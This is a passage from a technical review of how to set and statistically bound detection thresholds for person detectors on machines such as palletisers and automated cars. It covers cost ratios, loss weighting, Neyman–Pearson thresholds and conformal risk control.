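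*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to hand a case to a human based on the time and whether the human's latest known answer was correct. With simulated annotators whose accuracy followed that of three real people, it classified everyday images 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurately than a system that ignored time. The gains were similar with the three people's actual answers, although the smallest was too small to confirm. Most of the improvement came from learning how people's accuracy usually declines. The system learns whether the human was right only in cases it hands over, so a system that rarely does so cannot detect when the human's accuracy has recovered. On a palletiser, it would also have to learn from misses, which are too dangerous to collect.

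Drivers may also take over too slowly. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed studies of drivers taking over from an automated car. In one large analysis, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average, with study means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and a minority of drivers needed far longer than the average. The software in the Tempe crash recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Giving drivers more time helps up to a point, but Liang and colleagues found that very early requests to take over make the outcome worse, partly because drivers can mistake them for false alarms.

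Remote operation adds a transmission delay, so *LAVQA* (2025) judges a command by how safe it will be when it takes effect rather than when the operator gives it. Cummings and colleagues, whose work *Introducing ROADS* (2025) discusses, consider it unsafe to expect a remote operator to take over a fast vehicle within seconds. On that view, remote takeover is an option only for vehicles that are moving slowly or have already stopped. A robot arm moving at one metre per second would travel 2.7 metres in the average takeover time, so it should stop before requesting human input. The human then decides whether to restart it, and the same cost table applies to that decision.

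### Who sets the price of an injury

All these thresholds depend on λ, which someone has to choose. Governments already put a monetary value on risks to life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental guidance* (2021) derives a "value of a statistical life" from what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. The department uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

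Suppose a needless stop costs a packing line $1 and one miss in 1,000 leads to a death. At the official value of a life, $14.2 million, the average miss costs $14,200, so λ is 14,200 and the threshold is 0.00007. If one miss in ten is fatal, λ is 1.42 million and the threshold falls to 0.0000007. The official value of a life rose by just over half in 13 years, whereas this change in the assumed death rate moves the threshold a hundredfold. Engineers could reduce the uncertainty about how often a miss kills by measuring it, without settling any ethical question.

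Many people object to putting a price on these errors at all. Li, Tong and Li (2020), in *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification*, call it "ethically impossible" to put a cost on telling a cancer patient that they are healthy. They report that in most applications experts cannot specify the costs, so researchers set them arbitrarily or by how well the resulting classifier predicts. The pricing may also be unfair, because the official figure reflects what people would pay to reduce their own risk, whereas in a factory the company pays for the stops and the worker bears the risk.

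Every threshold *t* on a calibrated detector implies a cost ratio λ of (1 − *t*)/*t*, even if the engineer refuses to state one. Leaving the threshold at 0.5 treats a crushed worker as equal to one false alarm, and setting it at 0.3 treats a crushed worker as equal to about 2.3 false alarms. Stating λ openly at least lets workers, insurers and regulators dispute it.

The main alternative to setting error costs is to fix a tolerable miss rate, as Neyman–Pearson classification does, and then minimise false alarms. Adjusting the costs until a classifier meets that rate on a test set does not guarantee that its true rate is as low. Li and colleagues tried this in simulations with a 10% limit on the worse error. The chosen classifiers almost always met the limit on the test set, but their true error rate exceeded it in 0 to 82.5% of runs, depending on the data and the method. *Abstaining Classification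 When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) also avoids setting costs, by capping the share of each class that the system may decline to classify. Someone still has to make the ethical decision of where to set the cap, but people may find a rate easier to discuss than a sum of money.

If no number of stops can outweigh a life, λ is infinite and the threshold is zero, so the machine must stop whenever there is any chance that a person is present. A network almost never outputs exactly zero, so the machine would almost never move. One objection to this rule is that stopping the machine can also hurt people, for example if they have to lift the boxes by hand. An alternative is to keep people physically out of the machine's reach, so that their safety no longer depends on the network's score.

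A milder demand is that the detector's threshold be set so that it misses nobody in the test data. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) does this for pedestrians in the foreground of single images. A machine using such a threshold can still move, but missing none of 1,000 people in a test is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.3%.

### Costs that change with speed and distance

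The cost of a miss depends on how fast the arm is moving and how far away the person is, as well as on the label "person", so a fixed cost of 10,000 does not fit every case. Elkan allows for this by letting the entries in the table vary from case to case. For example, approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. Engineers then have to estimate the cost of each case as well as its probability, a drawback Elkan noted in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001).

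Slowing an arm from 2 metres per second to 0.1 cuts its kinetic energy by a factor of 400. If harm were proportional to energy, λ would fall from 10,000 to 25 and the threshold would rise to about 0.04. The machine could then respond to a doubtful score by slowing down, and stop only if the doubt remained. But energy is an incomplete measure of harm, because a slow arm can still crush someone against a conveyor belt.

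Calibration matters even more when a car chooses its speed according to the probability that the road is clear. Allikivi and colleagues give a simple model in which a car gains *x* from driving at risk level *x* on a clear road and loses a power of *x* if there is an obstacle. If the loss is *x*² and the true probability of a clear road is 0.99, the best risk level is 49.5, with an average gain of about 24. A car that estimates the probability at 0.98 drives more slowly and still gains about 18 on average. A car that estimates it at 0.999 chooses about ten times the best level and loses about 2,000 on average.

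### One decision or many frames

The cost table describes a single decision, but the palletiser makes one for every frame. Missing a person in the first of five frames does harm only if the palletiser also misses them in the other four. If the frames are independent and the miss rate is 10%, the probability of missing the person in all four is 0.0001. The first miss then has an expected cost of 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, the same as a false alarm, and the threshold for the first frame could be as high as 0.5. But if a miss in the first frame always means misses in the other four, it costs the full 10,000 and the threshold must stay at 0.0001.

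The same assumption affects how the machine combines evidence. Suppose the odds of a person being present are 1 to 100 before the camera takes any frames, and each frame alone would cut those odds tenfold. Five independent frames reduce the probability to about one in ten million, and the arm moves. If the frames are nearly identical, together they provide little more evidence than one frame, so the probability is still about one in a thousand and the arm should stop.

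The safest response is to treat a whole approach as one decision and to assume that its frames fail together until measurements show otherwise. The engineer then has to calibrate on separate approaches, which take far longer to collect than frames. A camera running at ten frames per second records 46,000 frames in under 80 minutes, but recording 46,000 approaches would take more than ten months at one every ten minutes, day and night.

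## Does training with unequal costs work?

Many engineers put the cost ratio into training instead of lowering the decision threshold. They usually multiply the loss, the penalty that training reduces, by a larger number for people than for objects.

If each person in the training data counts λ times as much as each object, a perfectly trained network outputs λ*p*/(λ*p* + 1 − *p*), where *p* is the true probability of a person. This score exceeds 0.5 exactly when *p* exceeds 1/(1 + λ), so weighting the loss leads to the same decisions as lowering the threshold to 1/(1 + λ). An engineer who does both applies λ twice. With λ = 10,000, the arm would then stop for anything with more than about one chance in 100 million of being a person.

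Training with unequal costs predates today's deep networks. Boosting builds a classifier by adding together many weak ones, and AdaBoost is its best-known form. In *Asymmetric Boosting*, Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos derived a version with unequal costs in its loss, which becomes AdaBoost when the costs are equal. In face detection, it outperformed eight earlier ways of adding costs to boosting. Deep networks have many more adjustable parameters, and cost weights affect them differently.

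### Cats against dogs

For *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, using 5,000 training images of each. They tried 17 weightings, from counting each cat 256 times as much as each dog to the reverse. They trained every network for 1,000 epochs (passes through the images) and repeated each weighting from nine random starting points.

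Early in training, the weights worked as intended, and networks with more weight on dogs labelled more test images as dogs. The difference shrank as training went on, and after 1,000 epochs the weight had no clear relation to the share of images labelled as dogs. The networks still got 15 to 20% of the test images wrong, so there were still plenty of errors that the weights could have shifted from one kind to the other.

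The differently weighted networks also mostly agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the randomness. Even so, the choice of weight seems to have affected the labels about as little as the choice of starting point did.

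Byrd and Lipton also saw the effect of the weights fade when the images were of cars and trucks, when 5% of the cat and dog labels were deliberately wrong, and when a language model judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. The language model took more than 100 epochs to settle, but engineers normally train it for only three or four. They may therefore stop training many practical systems while the weights still have some effect.

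A smaller replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025), supports the main result. It used weights of up to 128 to 1 on the same cat and dog images, with three random starting points. The effect of the weighting was gone by about epoch 230.

### Why the effect fades

A large network can usually learn to label every training image correctly. After that, there is no trade-off between missing cats and missing dogs in the training data, and the loss can fall further only if the network becomes more confident. With cross-entropy, the usual loss, the penalty on a correctly labelled example shrinks roughly as *e*^(−*m*), where *m* is the margin by which the score is on the correct side of the boundary. As training scales up all the margins, the few examples nearest the boundary come to account for most of the loss. The boundary therefore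 drifts towards the maximum-margin solution, the position that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples on both sides.

A case with only two training examples shows what happens to the weight. Suppose a single measurement distinguishes people from cartons, with one person at +1 and one carton at −1, and the person has weight *w*. The boundary is at *b*, and the score rises with steepness *s*. The loss is then approximately

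*w* · *e*^(−*s*(1 − *b*)) + *e*^(−*s*(1 + *b*)),

which is smallest at *b* = −ln(*w*)/(2*s*). With *w* = 256 and *s* = 5, the boundary is at −0.55, much nearer the carton, so the network treats most of the space between the two as "person". When *s* reaches 50, the boundary is at −0.055. As *s* keeps growing, it approaches 0, where it would have been without any weight.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) explain this more simply in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* Giving an example a weight of three is the same as putting three copies of it in the training set. The maximum-margin boundary depends only on where the examples are, so extra copies cannot move it.

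The effect of the weights can fade very slowly. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that for linear classifiers, weights change the speed of training but not the final direction of the boundary, as long as a straight boundary can separate the classes. Their upper bound on the remaining gap from that final direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of training steps. Halving the bound reached after 1,000 steps would take a million steps. If the classes overlap, so that some errors are unavoidable, the weights shift the boundary permanently.

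Weights can still be useful early in training, particularly when one class is rare. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with only 10. Ordinary training separated the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, the network improved on all four together and separated them by about step 70. In their mathematical model, both kinds of training eventually reach the same solution. If few of a palletiser's training images contain people, weighting may mainly affect how soon the network learns to recognise them.

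### What preserves the effect

Anything that stops the scores from growing without limit should keep the boundary displaced. L2 regularisation does this by penalising large parameters, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit parameter size, and it made no difference.

Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also seemed to help. One type of network still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs with batch normalisation, but not when Byrd and Lipton removed it. They could not say exactly why.

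Stopping training early also preserves some of the effect. But with all these remedies, the final asymmetry depends on the strength of a penalty or the number of epochs as well as on the weight, so an engineer who sets λ = 10,000 cannot tell from that number alone how large that asymmetry will be.

Removing training examples had a more lasting effect than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton discarded some images of one class, the network labelled more test images as the other class, and weights did not correct this. Vo also found that weights failed to correct an imbalance between cats and dogs, although they helped a small network on artificial two-dimensional data. For a palletiser, the equivalent would be to discard images of cartons until people made up a large share of the data, but the network would then train on fewer of the odd cartons that cause false alarms.

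Wang and colleagues attributed the fading to the exponential tail of cross-entropy and replaced that tail with one that falls as a power of the margin, such as 1/*m*. In the two-example case, the total loss becomes (1/*s*) · [*w*/(1 − *b*) + 1/(1 + *b*)]. The steepness *s* now scales both terms equally, so it doesn't affect where the minimum is. With *w* = 256, the boundary stays at −0.88 however long training continues.

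They tested the new loss on photographs with ten cats for every dog, and on faces in which some combinations of sex and hair colour were rare. They trained all the networks until they made no errors on the training data. On balanced test sets, the weighted heavy-tailed loss was significantly more accurate than weighted cross-entropy, by as much as nine percentage points. But after a long search for good settings, another loss did two points better on the cats and dogs, and discarding surplus images was also highly competitive.

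The experiments were about rare classes rather than unequal harm. In the linear model that Wang and colleagues analysed as part of the theory behind them, the weight should be roughly the cube of the imbalance, so a ratio of 10 to 1 would call for a weight of about 1,000. Even where the effect of weighting lasts, then, entering a cost ratio directly as the weight may give a value far from the best one.

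Another option is to retrain only the last layer of a trained network, using loss weights. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies this for data that the last layer cannot fully separate. Some training errors then remain, and the loss weights can still determine which ones. The paper also cites earlier work in which loss weights had less effect on larger models than on smaller ones.

### Adjusting the scores afterwards

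The simpler alternative is to train the network normally and lower the threshold afterwards. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), a collection of images for warning visually impaired pedestrians about obstacles, compares six detectors at a threshold of 0.25 and notes that a deployed system could find more obstacles by lowering it. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) describes a system that sets its detector's threshold at 0.1 to catch small and partly hidden people, then filters out the false alarms in later stages.

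Some changes inside a network have the same effect as adjusting its finished scores. In a side experiment in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, Ji (2026) edited a constant that a small detector adds to its scores. The number of small objects it found rose from 3 to 9 out of 43. An equivalent adjustment to the finished scores, with the network unchanged, gave the same detections and missed the same 34 objects.

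Long training can weaken this method too, if the engineer takes the threshold from the formula. In the two-example case, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 1/257 moves the boundary by ln(256)/*s*, which also shrinks as the network becomes more confident. But the engineer can keep lowering the threshold until the detector finds enough of the people in a held-out set. Each attempt takes seconds, whereas trying a new weight requires retraining the network.

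A threshold cannot change the order of the scores. If a worker behind shrink-wrap scores lower than a thousand cartons, any threshold low enough to detect the worker also stops the arm for those cartons. Only better training or better sensors can raise the worker's rank. Weighted training is therefore worth the extra trouble only if it finds more people at the same rate of false alarms, since lowering the threshold can already find more people at a higher rate.

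### Weighting pedestrians by danger

In *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024) gave extra weight only to pedestrians the car might soon hit. They started from the focal loss, which reduces the influence of examples the detector already labels confidently. Apart from a constant, it is −(1 − *p*)^2 · log *p*, where *p* is the score for the correct label. For a pedestrian in danger, they lowered the exponent from 2 towards 1, which increases the penalty. The time of the earliest possible collision counted for two thirds of the danger rating and the distance to the car for one third.

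They tested two detectors on recorded street scenes. They classed 159 pedestrians as critical, meaning that each was within 20 metres and the car could reach them in under 1.7 seconds. The table converts the published rates into numbers of people.

| Loss | RetinaNet: critical pedestrians found | FCOS: critical pedestrians found |
|---|---|---|
| Focal loss, exponent 2 | 140 | 146 |
| Focal loss, exponent 1 for everyone | 143 | 132 |
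| Exponent lowered according to danger | 144 | 151 |

Precision, the share of reported pedestrians who were real, hardly changed. It fell from 0.782 to 0.778 for RetinaNet and rose from 0.316 to 0.322 for FCOS, so the gain doesn't seem to come just from a change of threshold. But the gain was four people for one detector and five for the other, and a different random starting point might produce differences of that size. RetinaNet found only one person fewer with the simpler change of lowering the exponent for everyone. Rating danger by distance alone found as many critical pedestrians as the full formula, with somewhat lower precision.

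The form of the loss may explain why the gain was small. Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1 divides the penalty by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the score the detector gives a pedestrian. The penalty becomes ten times as large at a score of 0.9, but grows by only 11% at 0.1, when the detector is close to missing the person. The extra weight therefore goes mostly to people the detector has already found, and it is far below a cost ratio of thousands.

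Lyssenko and colleagues trained with the new loss for only about four epochs, so their results don't contradict the fading that Byrd and Lipton found. Nobody has reported whether the advantage would last for hundreds of epochs.

Recent work on larger detectors weights the position of the box instead of the label. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, score the overlap between the predicted and the real box so that the parts of an object nearest the car count most. Their loss therefore penalizes placing a truck too far away more than placing it too close. They added this loss to SparseDrive, a network that plans a path from camera images. On average across ten training runs, the collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while a standard detection score dropped slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5.

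This is a larger relative improvement than in the pedestrian study, and the ten runs make chance a less likely explanation. The argument about fading doesn't apply directly, because it concerns labels, whereas a box can almost always fit a little better. But the loss improves only the boxes the detector produces, so it doesn't help when the detector produces no box for a person.

### Predicting a robot's failures

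*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) compared how well simple and flexible models predicted, from a robot's recent movements and distance readings, whether it would get into trouble within the next five seconds. Straying from the route had a cost of 1, a near miss (coming within 0.8 metres of an obstacle) had a cost of 5, and a collision had a cost of 25. Each training case had a weight of one plus twice its cost, so a near miss counted 11 times as much as an uneventful moment.

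Across 2,000 simulated journeys, logistic regression, a simple linear model, predicted 98.5% of severe failures with the weights, up from 85.1% without them. A neural network had less room to improve, and its share rose from 99.1% to 99.7%. This meant it missed about a third as many severe failures as before, and its false alarms did not noticeably increase. The software library Ferzana used could not weight examples for the network, so the study repeated the costly ones instead.

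The linear model's gain came with many more false alarms.

| Training of the linear model | Severe failures predicted | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classes balanced, severity ignored | 85.1% | 14.3% |
| The same, with a lower threshold | 91.8% | 23.7% |
| Weighted by severity | 98.5% | 33.3% |
| Weighted by severity, speed, distance and sensor noise | 99.8% | 49.9% |

The method in each row finds more failures and raises more false alarms than the one above, so the table alone can't establish that any of the methods is better than lowering the threshold further. Ferzana compared the last two fairly, at a false-alarm rate of about a third, and they predicted 98.4% and 98.6% of the severe failures. Almost all the apparent advantage of the more elaborate weights therefore came from a more cautious operating point. Ferzana made no such comparison between weights and a lower threshold.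 A general measure of how well the linear model ranked failures above uneventful moments fell slightly with the weights, from 0.943 to 0.934, which suggests that much of their gain also came from a change of operating point.

On data from a real wall-following robot, the weights raised the linear model's result from 67.9% to 100%, but the neural network's stayed at 88.5%. Ferzana suggests that the data set of 5,441 examples was too small relative to the network for repeated examples to move its boundary. The maximum-margin argument also predicts that the boundary won't move if a network can fit all its examples. The test was indirect, however, because the data contained no failures and Ferzana counted sharp right turns as emergencies instead.

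The main simulation contained no collisions, but in a separate one with a worse controller, 108 of 600 journeys ended in a collision. With the most elaborate weights, the linear model predicted 98.4% of collision cases, up from 85.0%, but its false-alarm rate reached 79.9%, which would keep a palletiser stopped most of the time.

### Zero errors on 5,792 points

Weighting errors unequally can also eliminate every dangerous error on the training data. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions*, simulated a two-link arm that had to move around irregular stacks of cargo. A small network learned a map of the area from 5,792 points labelled safe or unsafe. The map is a function *B*, positive where the arm may go and negative where it may not. The controller alters any command that would take the arm into the negative region.

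Hu and colleagues kept the cost of marking a safe point as unsafe at 1 and varied the cost of the opposite error.

| Cost of marking an unsafe point as safe | Unsafe points marked safe | Safe points marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 82 |
| 2 | 19 | 157 |
| 5 | 1 | 314 |
| 6.92 | 0 | 387 |
| 10 | 0 | 482 |

The theory explains why the weights work here. The network has only 100 hidden units, with fixed random parameters, and training adjusts only the output layer, with an L2 penalty. The network can't label all the points correctly, so the cost determines which errors remain.

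Hu and colleagues derived the figure of 6.92 from a theorem that gives the lowest cost at which every unsafe training point falls on the correct side by a chosen margin. It is not an estimate of how bad a collision would be. They counted zero errors on those same training points, so the count by itself gives no information about the space between them.

They do state conditions for extending the result to that space. Suppose *B* is at most −ε at every unsafe training point and changes by at most *L* per metre. Then *B* is negative everywhere within ε/*L* of each of those points. If every part of the real obstacle is within that distance of an unsafe training point, the map covers the whole obstacle. The arm then stays clear as long as it starts in a permitted state, the obstacle does not change between updates, and the controller can always find a permissible command.

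An engineer may be able to check that condition for a flat map. Hu and colleagues spread 5,000 of their points over a 20-by-20-metre area, which puts neighbours about 28 centimetres apart, and placed the rest along the edges of the obstacles. Even on a regular grid with that spacing, *B* would have to stay negative within 20 centimetres of each point inside an obstacle.

The condition cannot be met for camera images. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has more than 900,000 numbers, so each image is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and no training set comes close to filling that space. A detector that misses nobody in its training images has only fitted those images. Byrd and Lipton's networks also fitted their training images, but still confused cats and dogs in at least 15% of the test images.

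## Statistical bounds on missed people

A held-out set gives an engineer better evidence than the training images do. If the people in it come from the same source as the people the machine will meet, the engineer can choose a threshold with a proven limit on misses. The proofs use only the scores of the held-out people and assume nothing about the network, so they hold even for a poor detector, though it will raise more false alarms at the required threshold.

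### Capping the worse error

Neyman–Pearson classification, the alternative to weighting each error, starts from a cap on the miss rate. For the palletiser, the engineer would set the cap at, say, 5% and choose the highest threshold that keeps the miss rate within it.

A common way to meet the cap is to lower the threshold until the detector misses no more than 5% of the held-out people. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on 1,000 simulated data sets, and the true error rate was below 5% in only about half. Some held-out sets happen to contain easier cases than usual, and a threshold fitted to them is too high for other people.

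Tong and colleagues leave a margin for this kind of luck and calculate how large it must be. The engineer scores *n* held-out people with the finished network, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the *k*-th lowest as the threshold. The detector then misses *k* − 1 of the held-out people. Its true miss rate exceeds the cap α only if fewer than *k* of them have scores in the lowest α of the whole population. Each person has a score that low with probability α, so the probability of breaking the cap is at most

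Σ C(*n*, *j*) · α^*j* · (1 − α)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = 0 to *k* − 1,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* people out of *n*. The engineer takes the largest *k* that keeps this sum at or below a chosen risk of failure, δ. With 1,000 held-out people and 5% for both α and δ, *k* is 39. The detector may therefore miss only 38 of the 1,000, or 3.8%, if the engineer wants to be 95% confident that it misses no more than 5% of people in general.

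If the held-out set is small, even its lowest score may be too high a threshold. With *k* = 1 the sum is (1 − α)^*n*, which is at most δ only if *n* is at least log δ / log(1 − α). At 95% confidence, bounding the miss rate at 5% therefore requires 59 held-out people, and bounding it at one in 10,000 requires 29,956.

Both numbers are close to three divided by the miss rate. This follows from the rule of three, which says that if something did not happen in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule's use in drug trials, where it puts an upper bound on the rate of a side effect that no patient had.

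If ten people a day came into the palletiser's view, recording 29,956 of them would take just over eight years. A safety standard could require far more. Ten people in an eight-hour shift is 1.25 an hour, so a detector that misses one person in 10,000 would miss about one every 8,000 hours. The most lenient IEC 61508 band allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. If every miss were dangerous, the detector could miss only one person in 125,000 to meet that limit. By the rule of three, showing this would take 375,000 people, or about a century of recording. Similar arithmetic determines how far a self-driving car must drive to show that it is safe.

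At more modest limits, the procedure works as intended. Li and colleagues repeated the simulations in which classifiers with tuned costs had exceeded a 10% error limit in up to 82.5% of runs. With Neyman–Pearson thresholds and a δ of 10%, 0 to 11% of runs exceeded it. They also developed a check for classifiers already trained with unequal costs. It uses held-out examples to estimate an upper bound on the worse error, and the true error exceeded that bound in 3 to 8% of trials. The plain error rate on the held-out examples underestimated the true error about half the time.

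Capping misses does not limit false alarms. Tong and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of mass killings by governments, using 6,365 records of which only 60 preceded a killing. With the best of three classifiers, the lowest cap on the miss rate that kept the false-alarm rate at or below 40% was about 20%, at 90% confidence.

### Conformal risk control

An image may contain several people, of whom the detector finds some and misses others. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, bound the average of any limited loss that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. Let *L*ᵢ(τ) be the share of people in held-out image *i* whom the detector misses at threshold τ. The engineer picks the highest τ for which

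(*L*₁(τ) + … + *L*ₙ(τ) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 is the loss on the next image if the detector misses everyone in it. Suppose the engineer could pool the *n* held-out images with the next one and choose the highest threshold at which the average loss over all *n* + 1 is within α. If the images are exchangeable, the next image is equally likely to be any member of the pool, so its expected loss is also within α. The engineer can't see the next image, so they assume its loss is 1. This gives the same threshold or a lower one, and lowering a threshold never adds misses.

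Even if the detector misses nobody in the held-out set, the left side is still 1/(*n* + 1). Meeting a limit of one in 10,000 therefore requires at least 9,999 images. If each image shows one person and the detector misses one person in the whole set, the minimum rises to 19,999.

| Limit on the miss rate | Held-out people needed for 95% confidence | Held-out images needed for a bound on the average |
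|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 9,999 |

The numbers in the last column are smaller because the guarantee is weaker. The limit applies to an average over all the held-out sets the engineer might have collected, as well as over future images. If the engineer has 9,999 images of one person each and sets the threshold at the lowest score, the probability that the true miss rate is above one in 10,000 is 0.9999^9,999, or 37%. In the other 63% of cases, the miss rate is low enough to bring the average down to the limit. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes a related method, risk-controlling prediction sets, that bounds the expected loss with a chosen confidence, as Neyman–Pearson thresholds do.

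Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on images of polyps in the gut, with 1,000 held-out images and a 10% limit on missed polyp area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the software missed 9.87% on average. The standard deviation between splits was 1.14 percentage points, so in many of them it missed more than 10%.

The bound also does not hold for each person separately. A worker crouching behind shrink-wrap might be missed every time while the average stays within the limit. Andéol and colleagues note that a guarantee for every image is impossible without further assumptions.

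To limit the share of people missed, the engineer also has to use only held-out images that contain people. In Andéol and colleagues' method, an image without any objects has a loss of zero. If one palletiser image in 1,000 contains a person and the engineer uses every kind of image, a detector that never reports anyone has an average loss of only 0.1%.

In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) calculates thresholds that limit the share of fire and smoke images a detector misses. A fire alarm needs only one decision per image, much like a robot that stops for any person. At a threshold of 0.5, one public detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and another missed 8.4%. For a limit of 5%, the calculated thresholds were typically 0.277 and 0.420, and both detectors then missed just under 5% on average. Tightening the limit to 1%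 raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.2% of the harmless images for one detector and from 1.4% to 6.9% for the other.

An engineer can't simply use the same formula to limit false alarms as well. Precision, for instance, can rise or fall as the threshold drops, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for such quantities the true loss can exceed the limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends the method to these quantities, provided the engineer chooses from a fixed list of settings and the held-out set is large compared with that list. This may make false alarms easier to control, but it doesn't reduce the number of people the held-out set must contain to bound misses.

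### People without a box

Many bounds for detectors cover only the objects that the detector has found. Taylor and colleagues describe a method that enlarges each box so that it contains the whole object about 90% of the time, but this rate counts only objects that scored above a fixed threshold. Suppose a detector finds 80 out of 100 people and draws adequate boxes around 72 of them. Its boxes are adequate for 90% of the people it found, but 28 of the 100 people have no adequate box. A bound on label errors also leaves out missed people, because a person without a box has no label to check.

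*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), a study of railway signals, includes missed objects in the loss but keeps the detector's threshold fixed at 0.3. It enlarges the boxes until they cover enough of the signals in each image. Enlarging boxes cannot work for an image that has none, and Taylor and colleagues note that two of the three detectors in the study could not meet the limit.

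Andéol and colleagues' method, Sequential Conformal Risk Control (SeqCRC), first sets the confidence threshold, then calculates how much to enlarge the boxes and how many labels to allow for each. The second stage depends on the threshold from the first, which would normally break the symmetry between held-out and future images. SeqCRC therefore calculates two confidence thresholds. The machine uses the stricter one, calculated with the added 1 in the formula, and the second stage uses a slightly more optimistic one, calculated without the added 1. The engineer can then use one held-out set for both stages.

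In the main version, the first stage only checks that there are enough boxes. If an image contains one worker and the detector draws its only box around a pallet, the first stage records no error. The second stage matches each real object to the nearest box and counts an error unless the enlarged box covers the object. This stage therefore accounts for the worker, but the method may have to enlarge the pallet's box until it also covers the worker. The method also assumes that the detector produces at least one box in every image.

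Andéol and colleagues calibrated SeqCRC on 2,500 everyday photographs and tested it on another 2,500. The combined error in boxes and labels stayed at or very close to its 10% limit. But under some settings, the boxes grew as large as the whole image and the label sets contained dozens of classes. Taylor and colleagues reran four configurations, and three produced an average of 38 to 67 possible labels per box, out of 80. A palletiser that stopped whenever "person" was among the possible labels would then stop for almost any carton.

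The rerun also revealed a probable bug in the original experiments. When the code processed photographs in batches, it put many boxes in the wrong place, and one detector's average precision fell from 0.45 to 0.11. The published error rates still stayed within the limit because the calibration enlarged the boxes to compensate. In one configuration, boxes grew to about 4.7 times their original width and height with the bug and 1.24 times without it. The guarantee holds even for a badly impaired detector, so an engineer who checks only the error rate may not notice the problem.

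### Bad weather and night

In their November 2026 weather study, Taylor and colleagues applied the first stage of SeqCRC to road images, with a stricter definition of a miss. An object counted as found only if a box of the right general type overlapped it enough. They left the detector, a widely used network named YOLOv8x, unchanged and set the limit on missed objects at 20%. They randomly split the images of fog, rain, snow and sand in half 200 times, each time using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it.

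| Where the threshold came from | Test images | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weather together | Fog | 25.1% | Not given |
| The same weather | Fog, rain, snow or sand | 18.8 to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| Clear days | Night | 28 to 36% | Not given |
| The same night conditions | Night | Within 20% | 43 to 117 |

The single threshold broke the limit in fog in 98% of the splits, so bad luck with the held-out images can't explain the failure. Averaging over all weather hid it. At night, the threshold from clear days missed up to 36% of objects, nearly twice the limit, although the detector and the formula were the same.

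The detector probably raised so many false alarms at night because it never drew a matching box around 11 to 18% of the objects, even at its lowest score setting of 0.001. Those misses took up most of the 20% allowance, so the threshold had to be low enough to catch nearly all the remaining objects. No threshold could have met a 10% limit.

The 20% limit covers missed vehicles, two-wheelers and people together, so it could be met even if the detector missed more than 20% of people. The set of bad-weather images is also small, with 187 to 256 cleanly labelled images per condition. With about 100 of them held out, the formula cannot support a limit below about 1%, however good the detector is.

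Taylor and colleagues also propose letting the user set the cost ratio, λ, instead of the miss rate. Their software estimates the probability that each box contains a real object and keeps the box if that probability is at least 1/(1 + λ). They fitted the estimates to 21,831 road images, but the estimates were too low in fog. Among boxes with an estimated probability of about 9%, which is the cutoff for λ = 10, 17% were real. The rule does not yet guarantee a limit on misses. They plan to add a guarantee by calculating the smallest λ that meets a miss limit in each condition and using it whenever the user chooses a smaller one.

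### Repeated frames and hidden groups

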